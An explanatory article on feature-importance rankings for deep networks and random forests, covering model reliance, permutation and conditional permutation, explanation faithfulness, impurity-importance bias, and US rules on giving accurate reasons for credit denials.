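# Feature Importance Computed Separately and Feature Importance Learned Inside a Deep Network

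## Feature-importance rankings and three ways to get one for a network

A feature-importance ranking orders a predictive model's input variables by how much each contributes to the model's predictions. Wojtas and Chen, in *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, say that a ranking can help people understand how a learning system reaches its decisions and discover which factors matter in a field, such as which genes are likely causes of a cancer. Some kinds of model produce a ranking with little extra work, but deep neural networks do not. People who want one for a network often train a second model on the same data, most commonly a random forest, and present the forest's ranking as an explanation of the network. But the forest may rely on different inputs from the network, in which case its ranking does not explain the network's predictions.

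The data usually come as a table. Each row is a case, each input column is a measured property, called a feature, and a further column holds the answer that the model should learn to predict. In an insurance example from Heaton (2018), *Feature Importance in Supervised Training*, the rows are policies, the features are the face amount, annual premium, term and applicant's age, and the model estimates how likely a policy is to lapse. Heaton remarks that the term might matter more than the face amount for predicting a lapse, and a ranking quantifies such comparisons.

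### Networks, trees and forests

A neural network turns the features of one row into a prediction by passing numbers through layers of simple units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and applies a fixed non-linear function f to the sum:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer has one neuron per class if the task is to sort cases into classes, and a single neuron if the task is to estimate a quantity. A network is deep if it has several layers between input and output.

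Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the known answers. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This is repeated many thousands of times. No single value in the finished network gives the importance of the annual premium, because the premium enters every first-layer neuron with a different weight and the later layers mix the results again. Heaton mentions an old shortcut, which is to look at the weights that lead out of each input. It is a rough guide at best, since later layers can cancel a large first-layer weight, and a weight may be large only because the feature's values are numerically small.

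A decision tree makes a prediction by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, each about a single feature, such as whether the premium is above 900 dollars or whether the applicant is under 40. The training program picks each question, or split, so that the cases within each resulting group have more similar outcomes than before. A random forest is a collection of trees, often several hundred. To make the trees differ, the program trains each one on a different random sample of the rows and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split. The forest's prediction is the average or majority vote of its trees' predictions. Because each split uses only one feature, the software can credit each feature with the splits that use it.

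A ranking of this kind is global, meaning that it covers the model's behaviour over the whole table. Other methods score the features for a single prediction, and these scores are called local. The two can differ a lot. In a lending model, past bankruptcy may rank low globally because few applicants have one, yet be the whole reason one applicant failed. Wojtas and Chen point out that local scores are often inconsistent with feature importance across the whole population, so accumulating them may not give a sound global ranking.

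### Three routes to a ranking

The first way is to compute a ranking separately from the network, using either another model, such as the forest, or a simple statistic on the same table, such as the correlation between a column and the known answers. Heaton presents the correlation coefficient as an estimate of each feature's importance "to the model", but the formula uses only the input column and the known answers, so the result doesn't depend on how good the network is or whether there is one.

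The second route is to train the network first and then analyze it. One way is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs, and interpret the surrogate instead of the network. A surrogate learns from the network's predictions, whereas a separate forest learns from the original answers in the table. A surrogate can also be a forest, so the type of model does not identify the route. The surrogate only approximates the network, and Figueroa Barraza, López Droguett and Martins (2021) warn in *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning* that its explanations may not correspond to the network's inner workings. The other way is to compute attributions, which are scores taken from the trained network itself. Heaton describes a simple method, which is to shuffle one column so that each case receives another case's value, run the same network again and measure how much its error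 rises. Shuffling preserves the overall spread of values in the column, and the method does not require training a new network for each feature.

The third way is to learn the scores while training the network. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues propose the simplest version, in which an extra layer next to the input learns how much importance to give each feature while the rest of the network learns to predict. Wojtas and Chen instead train two networks together, a selector that searches for a good subset of features and an operator that makes predictions from that subset. Scores learned in these ways come from the model they are meant to explain, but whether they describe it correctly still needs testing.

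People use the word "post-hoc" for both of the first two routes, although only the second examines the network. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues, following a taxonomy by Fan and colleagues, use it for techniques that people apply after training, with external tools. They contrast these with "ad hoc" techniques, which alter the model to make it easier to understand. In practice, people also call an explanation post-hoc when it comes from a forest trained beside the network. But one could compute the forest's ranking before the network exists, and replacing the network with a broken one would not change it.

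### Filter, wrapper and embedded methods

The habit of using forests comes from feature selection, the older task of deciding which columns to give a model. Its methods fall into three families, which Figueroa Barraza and colleagues describe as follows.

Filter methods score the columns with a statistic before training. Common choices are the correlation with the answer, the chi-squared test, and mutual information, which measures how much knowing the column reduces uncertainty about the answer. Filters take little compute, but the usual ones score each column alone. If the answer depends on whether two switches are in the same position, and all four combinations are equally common, neither switch correlates with the answer, so a filter of this kind discards both.

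Wrapper methods train the model repeatedly on different subsets of the features and keep the subset that works best. This can find features that work well together, but it takes a lot of computation. One of the data sets in Figueroa Barraza and colleagues' work has 100 features that describe the vibration of a ball bearing, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten of them. A wrapper can try only a tiny share of these because each trial requires training the model again.

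Embedded methods select features during training. LASSO, for example, is a form of linear regression that penalizes the size of the coefficients, which drives many of them to exactly zero. A random forest also selects features as it trains, by choosing them at each split. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues note that an embedded method cannot be separated from its own algorithm, and that ordinary networks have no embedded method. Using one with a network therefore requires training more than one model.

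These labels therefore depend on which model makes the final prediction. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues list LASSO as an embedded method. Wojtas and Chen list it among the filters, because in their experiments LASSO picked the columns and a separate neural network made predictions from them. Likewise, a forest is an embedded method for its own predictions but a filter for a network trained alongside it. It is a far better filter than simple correlation, but just as independent of the network.

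A forest is still an attractive choice because it has a built-in score, usually trains within seconds or minutes on a table of moderate size, and needs little tuning. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues, by contrast, describe the search for a suitable network as slow and intricate. Wojtas and Chen name forests and regularised linear models such as LASSO as the two off-the-shelf ranking methods, and of these the forest handles nonlinear relationships much better. In one of their tests, they generated cases with ten columns, of which only the first four mattered. In one class, all ten columns held random numbers centred on zero. In the other, the squares of the first four added up to between 9 and 16. Each column has the same average in both classes, so a linear method cannot tell the classes apart. The forest found all four relevant columns in all five repetitions, as did every other method tested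 except LASSO.

That is good evidence that a forest can find the informative columns in a table, but weaker evidence about networks. On this test and two similar ones, the ranking from Wojtas and Chen's own networks agreed with the forest's on the relevant features, but their network predicted significantly better, so it must have been computing something different from those columns. The data were also artificial, with six or seven of the ten columns pure noise, which makes agreement easier than it would be in a table full of overlapping measurements.

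### Reasons for a credit denial

The difference hardly matters for some uses, but it does for lenders in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give reasons to an applicant it turns down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons may relate only to factors in that system, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the denial. If "age of automobile" was such a factor, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

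The interpretation also covers lenders who decide in two stages. If an applicant passes the automatic scoring and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the scoring system considered the same factors. A lender that decided with a network but took its reasons from a forest trained on the same loan records would seem to face the same objection, because the forest did not make the decision. A global ranking has the further defect of being the same for every applicant.

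The interpretation doesn't require lenders to choose the reasons by any particular method. The two methods it describes suit a scorecard, which gives the applicant points for each factor. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average, either among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. For example, if an applicant gets 12 points for length of residence and 25 for income, and those who just passed average 30 and 28, the shortfalls are 18 and 3, so length of residence ranks first. A deep network doesn't award points per factor, so someone has to calculate an equivalent. The interpretation allows other methods if their results are substantially similar.

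For three years the CFPB had guidance that applied these requirements to machine learning. In a May 2022 circular, it stated that a lender could not use as an excuse that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In a second circular, CFPB (2023), it stated that in many circumstances lenders may not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when those reasons do not match the real ones, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023).

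The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It gave general reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025): guidance should exist only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance, the Bureau was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. None of these reasons is specific to algorithmic lending, and the Bureau added that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

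The underlying requirement remained in place. The Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July 2026, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern other matters, chiefly the end of liability for neutral-looking practices that fall harder on one group. In late August, the official interpretation still contained the sentence about factors actually scored. The status of the guidance is less clear. In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column in the mortgage trade press, Liput (2026) reports a new circular of May 2026 on complex algorithms. The description matches the withdrawn 2022 circular so closely that it may be a mix-up, and it would be unwise to rely on the column without the circular itself.

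Bank examiners received their own framework in November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) supervises national banks, and "super intelligence" is the federal government's current term for AI in general. The framework creates no new requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), AI does not change a bank's legal obligations but can make it harder to explain an outcome. The campaign group Better Markets objected that the framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants lenders to guarantee an explanation for every adverse credit decision they make with AI, and it wants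 independent audits of the models.

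## What it means for a model to use a feature

A scorecard uses a factor if it assigns points for that factor. A network takes in every column of the table, so in a trivial sense it uses them all. Saying that it uses one feature more than another requires deciding what to measure. At least four quantities are called importance: how informative a feature is about the outcome, how much one trained model relies on it, how much accuracy drops when a model is trained without it, and how much the feature changed a single prediction.

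In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) sort global scores in a similar way. Users of their software can study the process that generates the data, a learning algorithm, or one fitted model. Only scores for a fitted model describe a particular network.

### Two identical columns

Suppose a table has two features, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, perhaps because someone exported the same sensor reading twice. The outcome is

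y = x₁ + noise

where x₁ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise is independent of x₁, with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.1. The loss is the average squared error. No model can get below 0.1, since nothing in the table predicts the noise.

The two columns are equally informative. Without any features, the best prediction is the average of y, which has a loss of 1.1. With either x₁ or x₂ alone, the loss can fall to 0.1, a reduction of 1.0. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) calls this reduction marginal importance. The paper defines it using the best possible predictor, so it is a property of the data and doesn't depend on any trained model.

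Reliance does depend on the model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as a ratio of two losses:

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

e_orig is the model's ordinary expected loss. e_switch is the same model's expected loss when the feature's value in one row is replaced with its value from another, independent row, while the rest of the row and its known answer stay the same. A reliance of 2 means that this replacement doubles the expected loss, and a reliance of 1 means that the loss doesn't change.

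For the model f = x₁, the ordinary loss is 0.1. Switching x₁ makes the model predict some other row's value, x₁′, so its error is x₁ − x₁′ + noise. The difference between two independent values has a variance of 2, so the switched loss is 2.1 and the reliance on x₁ is 2.1/0.1 = 21. Switching x₂ changes nothing, so the reliance on x₂ is 1. The model f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 is just as accurate, but switching one column moves its prediction only half as far. The switched loss is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the reliance on each feature is 6. In general, if a model's two weights add up to 1, its reliance on a feature with weight a is 1 + 20a².

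With real data, one has to estimate the switched loss. Shuffling the feature's column once gives an estimate, but Fisher and colleagues average over every ordered pair of different rows, which removes the randomness of a single shuffle. A table of 1,000 rows has 999,000 such pairs. If that takes too long, they split the table in half and swap the feature's values between the halves.

Reliance can fall below 1. The model f = −x₁ gets the direction of the relationship backwards and has an ordinary loss of 4.1. Scrambling x₁ reduces the loss to 2.1, so the model's reliance on x₁ is about 0.5. The ratio also depends on how accurate the model is. If the noise had a variance of 0.01, the reliance of f = x₁ on x₁ would be 201, although scrambling would still add exactly 2 to the loss. This doesn't affect the order of features within one model, but it makes ratios from different models hard to compare.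 Fisher and colleagues also allow reliance to be measured as the difference between the two losses.

Retraining ablation measures how much worse a model becomes when it is trained again without a feature. A model retrained without x₁ can use x₂ and still reach a loss of 0.1, and removing only x₂ does not increase the loss either. Each feature therefore gets a score of zero, but removing both raises the loss to 1.1 and leaves the model with no predictive ability. Fisher and colleagues call this measure algorithm reliance because the original and retrained models share only the algorithm that fitted them. They point out that it does not measure how much either model relies on the feature.

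For deep networks, this retraining also takes a lot of compute. Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, approximate it with less compute by fitting a penalized logistic regression to features derived from the existing network's gradients, instead of training a new network. They are still estimating how much accuracy the best predictor would lose without the feature, not how much the existing network relies on it.

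The remaining quantity, attribution, concerns a single prediction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) describes an attribution method as a mapping from an input and a model to one number per feature. A common requirement, called completeness, is that these numbers add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that input and its prediction for some baseline input. For a row with x₁ = x₂ = 2 and a baseline where both are 0, the natural attributions for f = x₁ are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while for the averaging model they are 1 and 1. In a row where both features are 0, all the attributions are 0, even though f = x₁ still relies on x₁ just as much.

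Informativeness and the results of retraining ablation are the same whichever model is examined, but reliance and local attribution vary between models. The table shows this for three models that make identical predictions whenever x₂ equals x₁.

| Model | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ | Attribution to x₁ when both are 2 | Attribution to x₂ when both are 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 21 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
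| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 81 | 21 | 4 | −2 |

All of these numbers are correct, and which one matters depends on the decision. Retraining ablation helps an engineer who wants to save money on sensors, because it shows that one of the two readings can be dropped. If the engineer wants to know what happens when the first sensor starts sending random readings to the current model, the relevant measure is reliance, because it is computed without retraining. With f = x₁ the predictions become useless, which the engineer could not learn from the retraining result.

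### Shared information

Features often overlap, and duplicate columns are an extreme case. When features overlap, even a feature's informativeness has several definitions. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen distinguish marginal, conditional and Shapley importance. Conditional importance is the value a feature adds once all the others are known, and Shapley importance is the average value it adds over every possible order of introducing the features. In the duplicate example, each column has a marginal importance of 1, a conditional importance of 0 and a Shapley importance of 0.5.

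They also give an example without exact copies. The outcome is the product of two independent features, Z and W, plus noise, and a third feature, Q, is an imperfect copy of Z. None of the three predicts anything by itself, so all the marginal values are zero. If Q has a correlation of 0.9 with Z, the conditional values are 0.19 for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q. Q's Shapley importance is positive, because Q helps predict the outcome when W is known but Z is not.

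Statisticians disagree about whether Q deserves that credit. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say giving Q credit is not an error. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose a minimal axiom that rules out such credit: a feature should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. They are interested in scientific discovery, where credit for a mere correlate is a false positive. But they accept that the right treatment of overlap depends on the goal. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap as predictors of house prices. One might discount both when looking for unique contributions, but not when looking for useful predictors.

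In the duplicate example, the axiom would give zero importance to both columns, even though together they carry all the relevant information. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest filtering out repeated columns beforehand. That is sensible for studying the data, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network that is already in use and was given both columns.

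### Inputs the model never saw

The model 2x₁ − x₂ has a reliance of 81 on x₁, but it makes the same predictions as f = x₁ on every real row. The two models differ in their reliance on x₁ only because scrambling a column creates rows where x₁ and x₂ differ, and the real data has no such rows.

The main objection to scrambling a feature is that it can create inputs unlike any in the training data. Hooker and Mentch's *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) gives the example of a model whose features include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, so the importance score depends partly on predictions that the training data never constrained. A later version, with Zhou as an additional co-author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

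Researchers tested how correlation between features affects their importance rankings. They generated 2,000 rows with ten features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of those features plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1. They then trained a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network with 20 hidden neurons, and repeated the experiment 50 times. When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them in the correct order. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the linear model still ranked the features correctly, but the forest and the network ranked those two above the other three features of equal weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

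The reason is how flexible models behave in regions without data, where scrambling puts many rows. In a simpler test, the outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ was irrelevant but strongly correlated with x₁. Near the real data, the forest's predictions followed x₁. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other is low, the trees extended averages from whichever end of the data they reached, so the predictions also varied with x₂. The predictions of 100 networks trained on similar data differed widely from one another in the empty regions.

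The damage can be much worse than a few swapped ranks. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to a data set of Boston house values. Shuffling the column for land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only about 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled rows than guessing the average every time. The effect was milder for their neural network. Shuffling inflated the score for highway access to about four times its restricted value, but highway access and property tax ranked highest either way.

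I would not call the scores simply wrong, because that depends on what they are compared with. Hooker and Mentch compare them with the weights that generated the data. The trained network does respond to x₂ in the empty regions, so a high score for x₂ can describe the network correctly even if it is false of the data. It is a poor explanation because this response may never affect a prediction anyone receives. However, some inputs from those regions do occur in practice, for instance when one of two sensors fails.

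### Conditional permutation

The usual response is to replace a feature's value with one that is plausible given the row's other features, rather than with a value from any row. Borgonovo and colleagues convert every column to a normal scale, predict the column in question from all the others, shuffle only the part that the others fail to predict, add it back to the prediction, and return to the original units. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between the features has the form of a Gaussian copula. In the Boston regression, the score for large-lot zoning fell from about 220 to 0.72, and highway access and property tax moved to the top of the ranking.

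This removes most of the impossible rows, but it also changes what is measured. Fisher and colleagues describe a conditional version of their own measure, which they say captures how much a model relies on information in a feature that the other features cannot supply. Exact copies contain no such information. Because x₂ determines x₁, the only plausible replacement for x₁ is its existing value, and the conditional reliance is 1 for both features in all three models. That is an odd description of f = x₁, which uses only x₁.

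The same drift occurs when two features are close copies. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. For f = x₁, plain scrambling still gives a reliance of 21 on x₁, but conditional scrambling adds only 0.38 to the loss, for a reliance of 4.8. Retraining without x₁ adds half as much, 0.19. Hooker and Mentch prove that this two-to-one relation holds approximately for linear models in general. So although conditional scrambling keeps the model fixed, its results move towards those of retraining ablation.

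*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes a serious argument for the conditional approach. It compares 26 explanation methods by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they examine and how they summarize the result. It argues that drawing from the conditional distribution is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. However, this approach can give credit to a feature that does not enter the model. In the row where both features are 2, someone who knows only x₂ can work out that f = x₁ will predict 2, so a conditional Shapley calculation splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂.

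*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats this as a choice between two aims, and uses two real data sets to argue that neither approach is right in general. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) says the earlier paper still favours plain replacement for explaining a model, and objects that putting the model first is itself a value judgement. The objection is fair for explanation in general, but weaker when people want to know about the model's own behaviour.

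A simple compromise is to scramble overlapping features together, taking both values from the same donor row. In the duplicate example, this creates no impossible rows, and the joint reliance is 21 for all three models. Joint scrambling cannot show which of the two columns a model uses, but the difference does not affect predictions on real rows.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have one of these properties without the other. For example, a ranking that lists the annual premium as the top cause of lapsed insurance policies will look right to an actuary, whether or not the network makes much use of the premium.

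Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may trust the prediction for reasons that had nothing to do with how the model made it. They also warn against testing faithfulness by whether explanations help people. A system could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which predictions to trust and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model worked.

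For the same reason, they say that tests of an explanation's faithfulness should not involve human judgements of its quality. They apply this to models with built-in explanations too, because someone still has to check the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable".

Checking it requires a more exact definition. One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find in the literature is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful. The three models in the duplicate example's table agree on every real row, but their reliance on x₁ is 21, 6 and 81, so model reliance is unfaithful by this test. Yet f = x₁ doesn't read x₂, and corrupting x₂ changes the predictions of only the other two models. The conflict goes away if "the same predictions" covers every possible input, including rows where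 the columns disagree.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for such a test. The scores must predict, within some tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the inputs, and the model must have seen that kind of intervention in training. The second condition answers the unseen-inputs objection, but it is hard to meet. An ordinary network trained only on matching copies fails it as soon as someone scrambles a single column, so the condition constrains how people train the model as well as how they explain it.

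Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that no single test is enough, because the general idea of faithfulness does not specify what an explanation claims. They compare tests that can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score after removing the features that an explanation names. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features, where a smaller drop is better.

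Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict. Suppose a made-up lending model adds 0.8 to an applicant's risk score for a bankruptcy, a debt in collection, or both, and 0.1 for a short time at the current address. An applicant with all three has a score of 0.9. Removing the bankruptcy changes nothing, because the debt still adds the 0.8, but keeping only the bankruptcy preserves 0.8 of the score. Removing the address lowers the score by 0.1, and keeping only the address preserves 0.1. An explanation that names only the address therefore rates higher on comprehensiveness, while one that names only the bankruptcy rates higher on sufficiency.

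Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the test should fit the explanation's purpose, and they work through credit-denial notices as an example. Completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the right total, is not enough either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods built to satisfy completeness pass a test for it trivially. For f = x₁ in the row where both features are 2, attributions of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all add up to the right total, but only the first pair matches what the model computes.

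### What a faithful global ranking should track

A faithful global ranking should track how much the fixed model relies on each feature. Informativeness doesn't measure this reliance, because it is the same for all three models in the table. Retraining ablation doesn't either, because it compares the model with a different one. Local attributions can be faithful, but Wojtas and Chen warned that they may not combine into a sound global ranking. For f = x₁, attributions of 2 in one row and −2 in another average to zero, even though the model depends only on x₁. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen note that a score can faithfully describe a fitted model's reliance on a feature and still misstate the feature's predictive value in the population.

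A claim that a model uses a feature has to state how the feature was scrambled. Plain scrambling shows which columns affect a model's output, but it may test the model on impossible rows. Conditional scrambling shows how much the model depends on the information unique to each column. When features overlap heavily, a joint score for the group is safer than either. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) also stresses that results from different methods mean different things, and that choosing the right method still takes expert knowledge.

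Reliance also misses some features that affect the predictions, because it counts only changes in the loss. Suppose we add a column x₃ of pure random numbers, with a variance of 1, and a badly trained model computes f = x₁ + 0.5x₃. Its loss is 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. Scrambling x₃ replaces one set of random numbers with another, so the loss stays at 0.35. The reliance on x₃ is therefore 1, the same as for a column that the model never uses, even though x₃ changes every prediction. Fisher and colleagues mention an alternative by Datta and colleagues that does detect x₃, because it measures how much the predictions change, whether or not the loss does. This measure is better for a lender explaining a refusal, since a column can cause a refusal without improving the model's accuracy.

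## How a random forest scores features

Random forests have two standard importance scores. Impurity importance adds up how well each feature's splits separated the classes during training. Permutation importance measures how much worse the trees do on held-out cases after one feature's values are shuffled. Either score can put a useless feature near the top of a ranking, and statisticians have proposed several fixes.

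### Impurity importance

Impurity measures how mixed the outcomes are in a group of cases. For classes, forests commonly use Gini impurity:

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

where p_k is the share of the group that belongs to class k. A group with a single class has an impurity of 0, and an even mix of two classes has 0.5. If the outcome is a quantity, the variance takes the place of G.

Suppose a tree starts with 100 insurance policies, 50 that lapsed and 50 that did not, and first asks whether the annual premium is above 900 dollars. For 60 policies the answer is yes, and 45 of these lapsed and 15 did not. For the other 40 the answer is no, and 5 of these lapsed and 35 did not. The new impurities are

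- 1 − 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.375 for the group of 60
- 1 − 0.125² − 0.875² = 0.21875 for the group of 40

The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.21875 = 0.3125. The split lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.3125, so the premium gets a credit of 0.1875.

Later splits count for less because fewer cases reach them. If the tree next uses age to divide the group of 60 into 40 policies (38 lapsed) and 20 policies (7 lapsed), the impurity within that group falls by 0.16. That group has 60% of the cases, so age gets a credit of 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. A feature's score in one tree is the sum of its credits over all its splits, and its score in the forest is the average over the trees. Software often rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.

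The credits in a tree always add up to the starting impurity minus the impurity left in the final groups. Classification trees in a forest typically grow until every final group contains a single class. The features in this example would then share exactly 0.5, even if none of them were related to lapsing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) point this out for the case where every feature is noise in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*.

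### Permutation importance

Each tree usually trains on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random with replacement from the table's rows and has as many rows as the table. Some rows are drawn several times, and about 37% are never drawn. These left-out rows, called the tree's out-of-bag cases, serve as a small test set.

The shuffling works as it does for a network, but the program repeats it for each tree, using that tree's out-of-bag cases. If a tree gets 30 of 37 cases right before the shuffle and 22 after, the feature scores 8/37, or about 0.22, in that tree. A feature scores 0 in any tree that never splits on it. The forest's score is again the average over all trees. This is close to model reliance measured as a difference, but it tests each tree separately, while the forest predicts by combining them.

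Permutation importance is much slower to compute than impurity importance. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, timed both on genetic data from 364 people with about 380,000 markers. Growing the forest and computing impurity importance took about 7 minutes, compared with 6 hours for permutation importance.

### Features with many distinct values

*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) used a simulation to show that the scores can be badly wrong when features differ in type. Each data set had 120 cases and five features: one continuous, and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, the outcome was a coin flip unrelated to any of the features, so all five should have scored the same. Over 1,000 runs, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with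 many categories.

In the second experiment, only the two-category feature was related to the outcome. With the strongest signal, the chance of a positive outcome was 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Impurity importance still failed to identify the feature, while permutation importance ranked it first in 93% of runs. But with the weakest signal (45% against 55%), permutation importance ranked it first in only 19% of runs, about the same as picking one of the five features at random. The useless features' scores averaged close to zero, but the scores of those with many categories varied so much that one of them often ranked first in a single run.

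The main cause of this bias is the search for the best split. A feature with two categories can divide the cases in one way, a feature with four categories in seven ways, and a feature with 20 in 524,287 ways. More possible splits make it more likely that one looks good by chance. Bootstrap sampling adds a smaller bias because it duplicates some rows and leaves out others, which exaggerates accidental patterns, especially where each category has only a few cases. A larger table does not remove this effect.

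Strobl and colleagues recommend a different forest, available in R as cforest. At each split, it first chooses the feature with a significance test that accounts for the number of categories. Each tree also trains on 63.2% of the rows, drawn without replacement. With both changes, permutation importance ranked the informative feature first in 37% of runs at the weakest signal and 99% at the strongest. The new forest also made fewer errors. At the strongest signal, its error rate was 34%, compared with 40% for the original forest and 30% for the best possible rule. So the many-valued features had been harming the original forest's predictions as well as its ranking.

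*Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (Tang, Levina and Zhu, 2026) describes how the problem persists in a tree model for data such as pupils linked by friendships. The model scores features by counting splits, which favours the friendship network because it can be split in two in so many ways.

### Credit earned on the training cases

A second fault of impurity importance is that it uses the same cases to choose the splits and to measure how good they are. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, compare this to judging a model by its error on the training data.

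The effect is worst at the bottom of a deep tree. Suppose only two cases are left in a group and they belong to different classes. Any feature on which they differ will separate them perfectly. A column of random decimals always will, whereas a fair coin flip will do so only half the time. Each of these splits earns little, but a deep tree has many of them. Li and colleagues prove that the total credit of all the noise features in a tree is, on average, at most

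C · d · log(np) / m

where n is the number of cases, p the number of features, d the maximum depth of the tree, m the smallest permitted size of a final group and C a constant. The proof assumes that the noise features are independent of the relevant ones. Larger final groups therefore reduce the problem, but forests usually work with small ones.

In one of Zhou and Hooker's tests, only a two-valued feature helped predict the outcome, and the other nine features, which had more values, were noise. With trees of depth 3, impurity importance gave the informative feature an average rank of about 4. At depth 10, it ranked that feature last in all 100 repetitions. They also added a column of random numbers to census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Impurity importance ranked that column third out of 14.

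In a sense these scores are accurate about the forest, since it did split on the random column, and those splits sorted the training cases into more uniform groups. But the scores mislead anyone who takes the ranking to show which features help the forest predict new cases.

### Repairing impurity importance

Li and colleagues found another way to write impurity importance that suggests a repair. In the worked split, the share of lapsed policies is 0.5 before the split, 0.75 in the first group and 0.125 in the second. The split therefore raises the predicted chance of a lapse by 0.25 for every policy in the first group, and lowers it by 0.375 in the second. For each policy, take the change in the predicted chance of what actually happened to it:

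- +0.25 for the 45 policies in the first group that lapsed, and −0.25 for the 15 that did not
- −0.375 for the 5 policies in the second group that lapsed, and +0.375 for the 35 that did not

The average over all 100 policies is 0.1875, the same as the credit computed from the impurities. *Interpreting Deep Forest through Feature Contribution and MDI Feature Importance* (He, Lyu and Jiang, 2023) uses this form to score features in stacks of forests, where later layers split mostly on the outputs of earlier ones.

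The solution is to keep the changes fixed and average them over the out-of-bag cases instead. If the premium had nothing to do with lapsing, about half of the out-of-bag policies in each group would have lapsed, so the gains and losses would cancel and the score would be close to zero. Recomputing the impurity decrease on out-of-bag cases does not work, because splitting a group never raises its weighted impurity, so even useless splits add to the score.

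Zhou and Hooker also use held-out cases, but they change the formula for Gini impurity, replacing each class's squared share with its share among the training cases times its share among the held-out cases. They prove that a feature unrelated to the outcome throughout the data then scores zero on average. In the census data, the random column's score fell to nearly zero.

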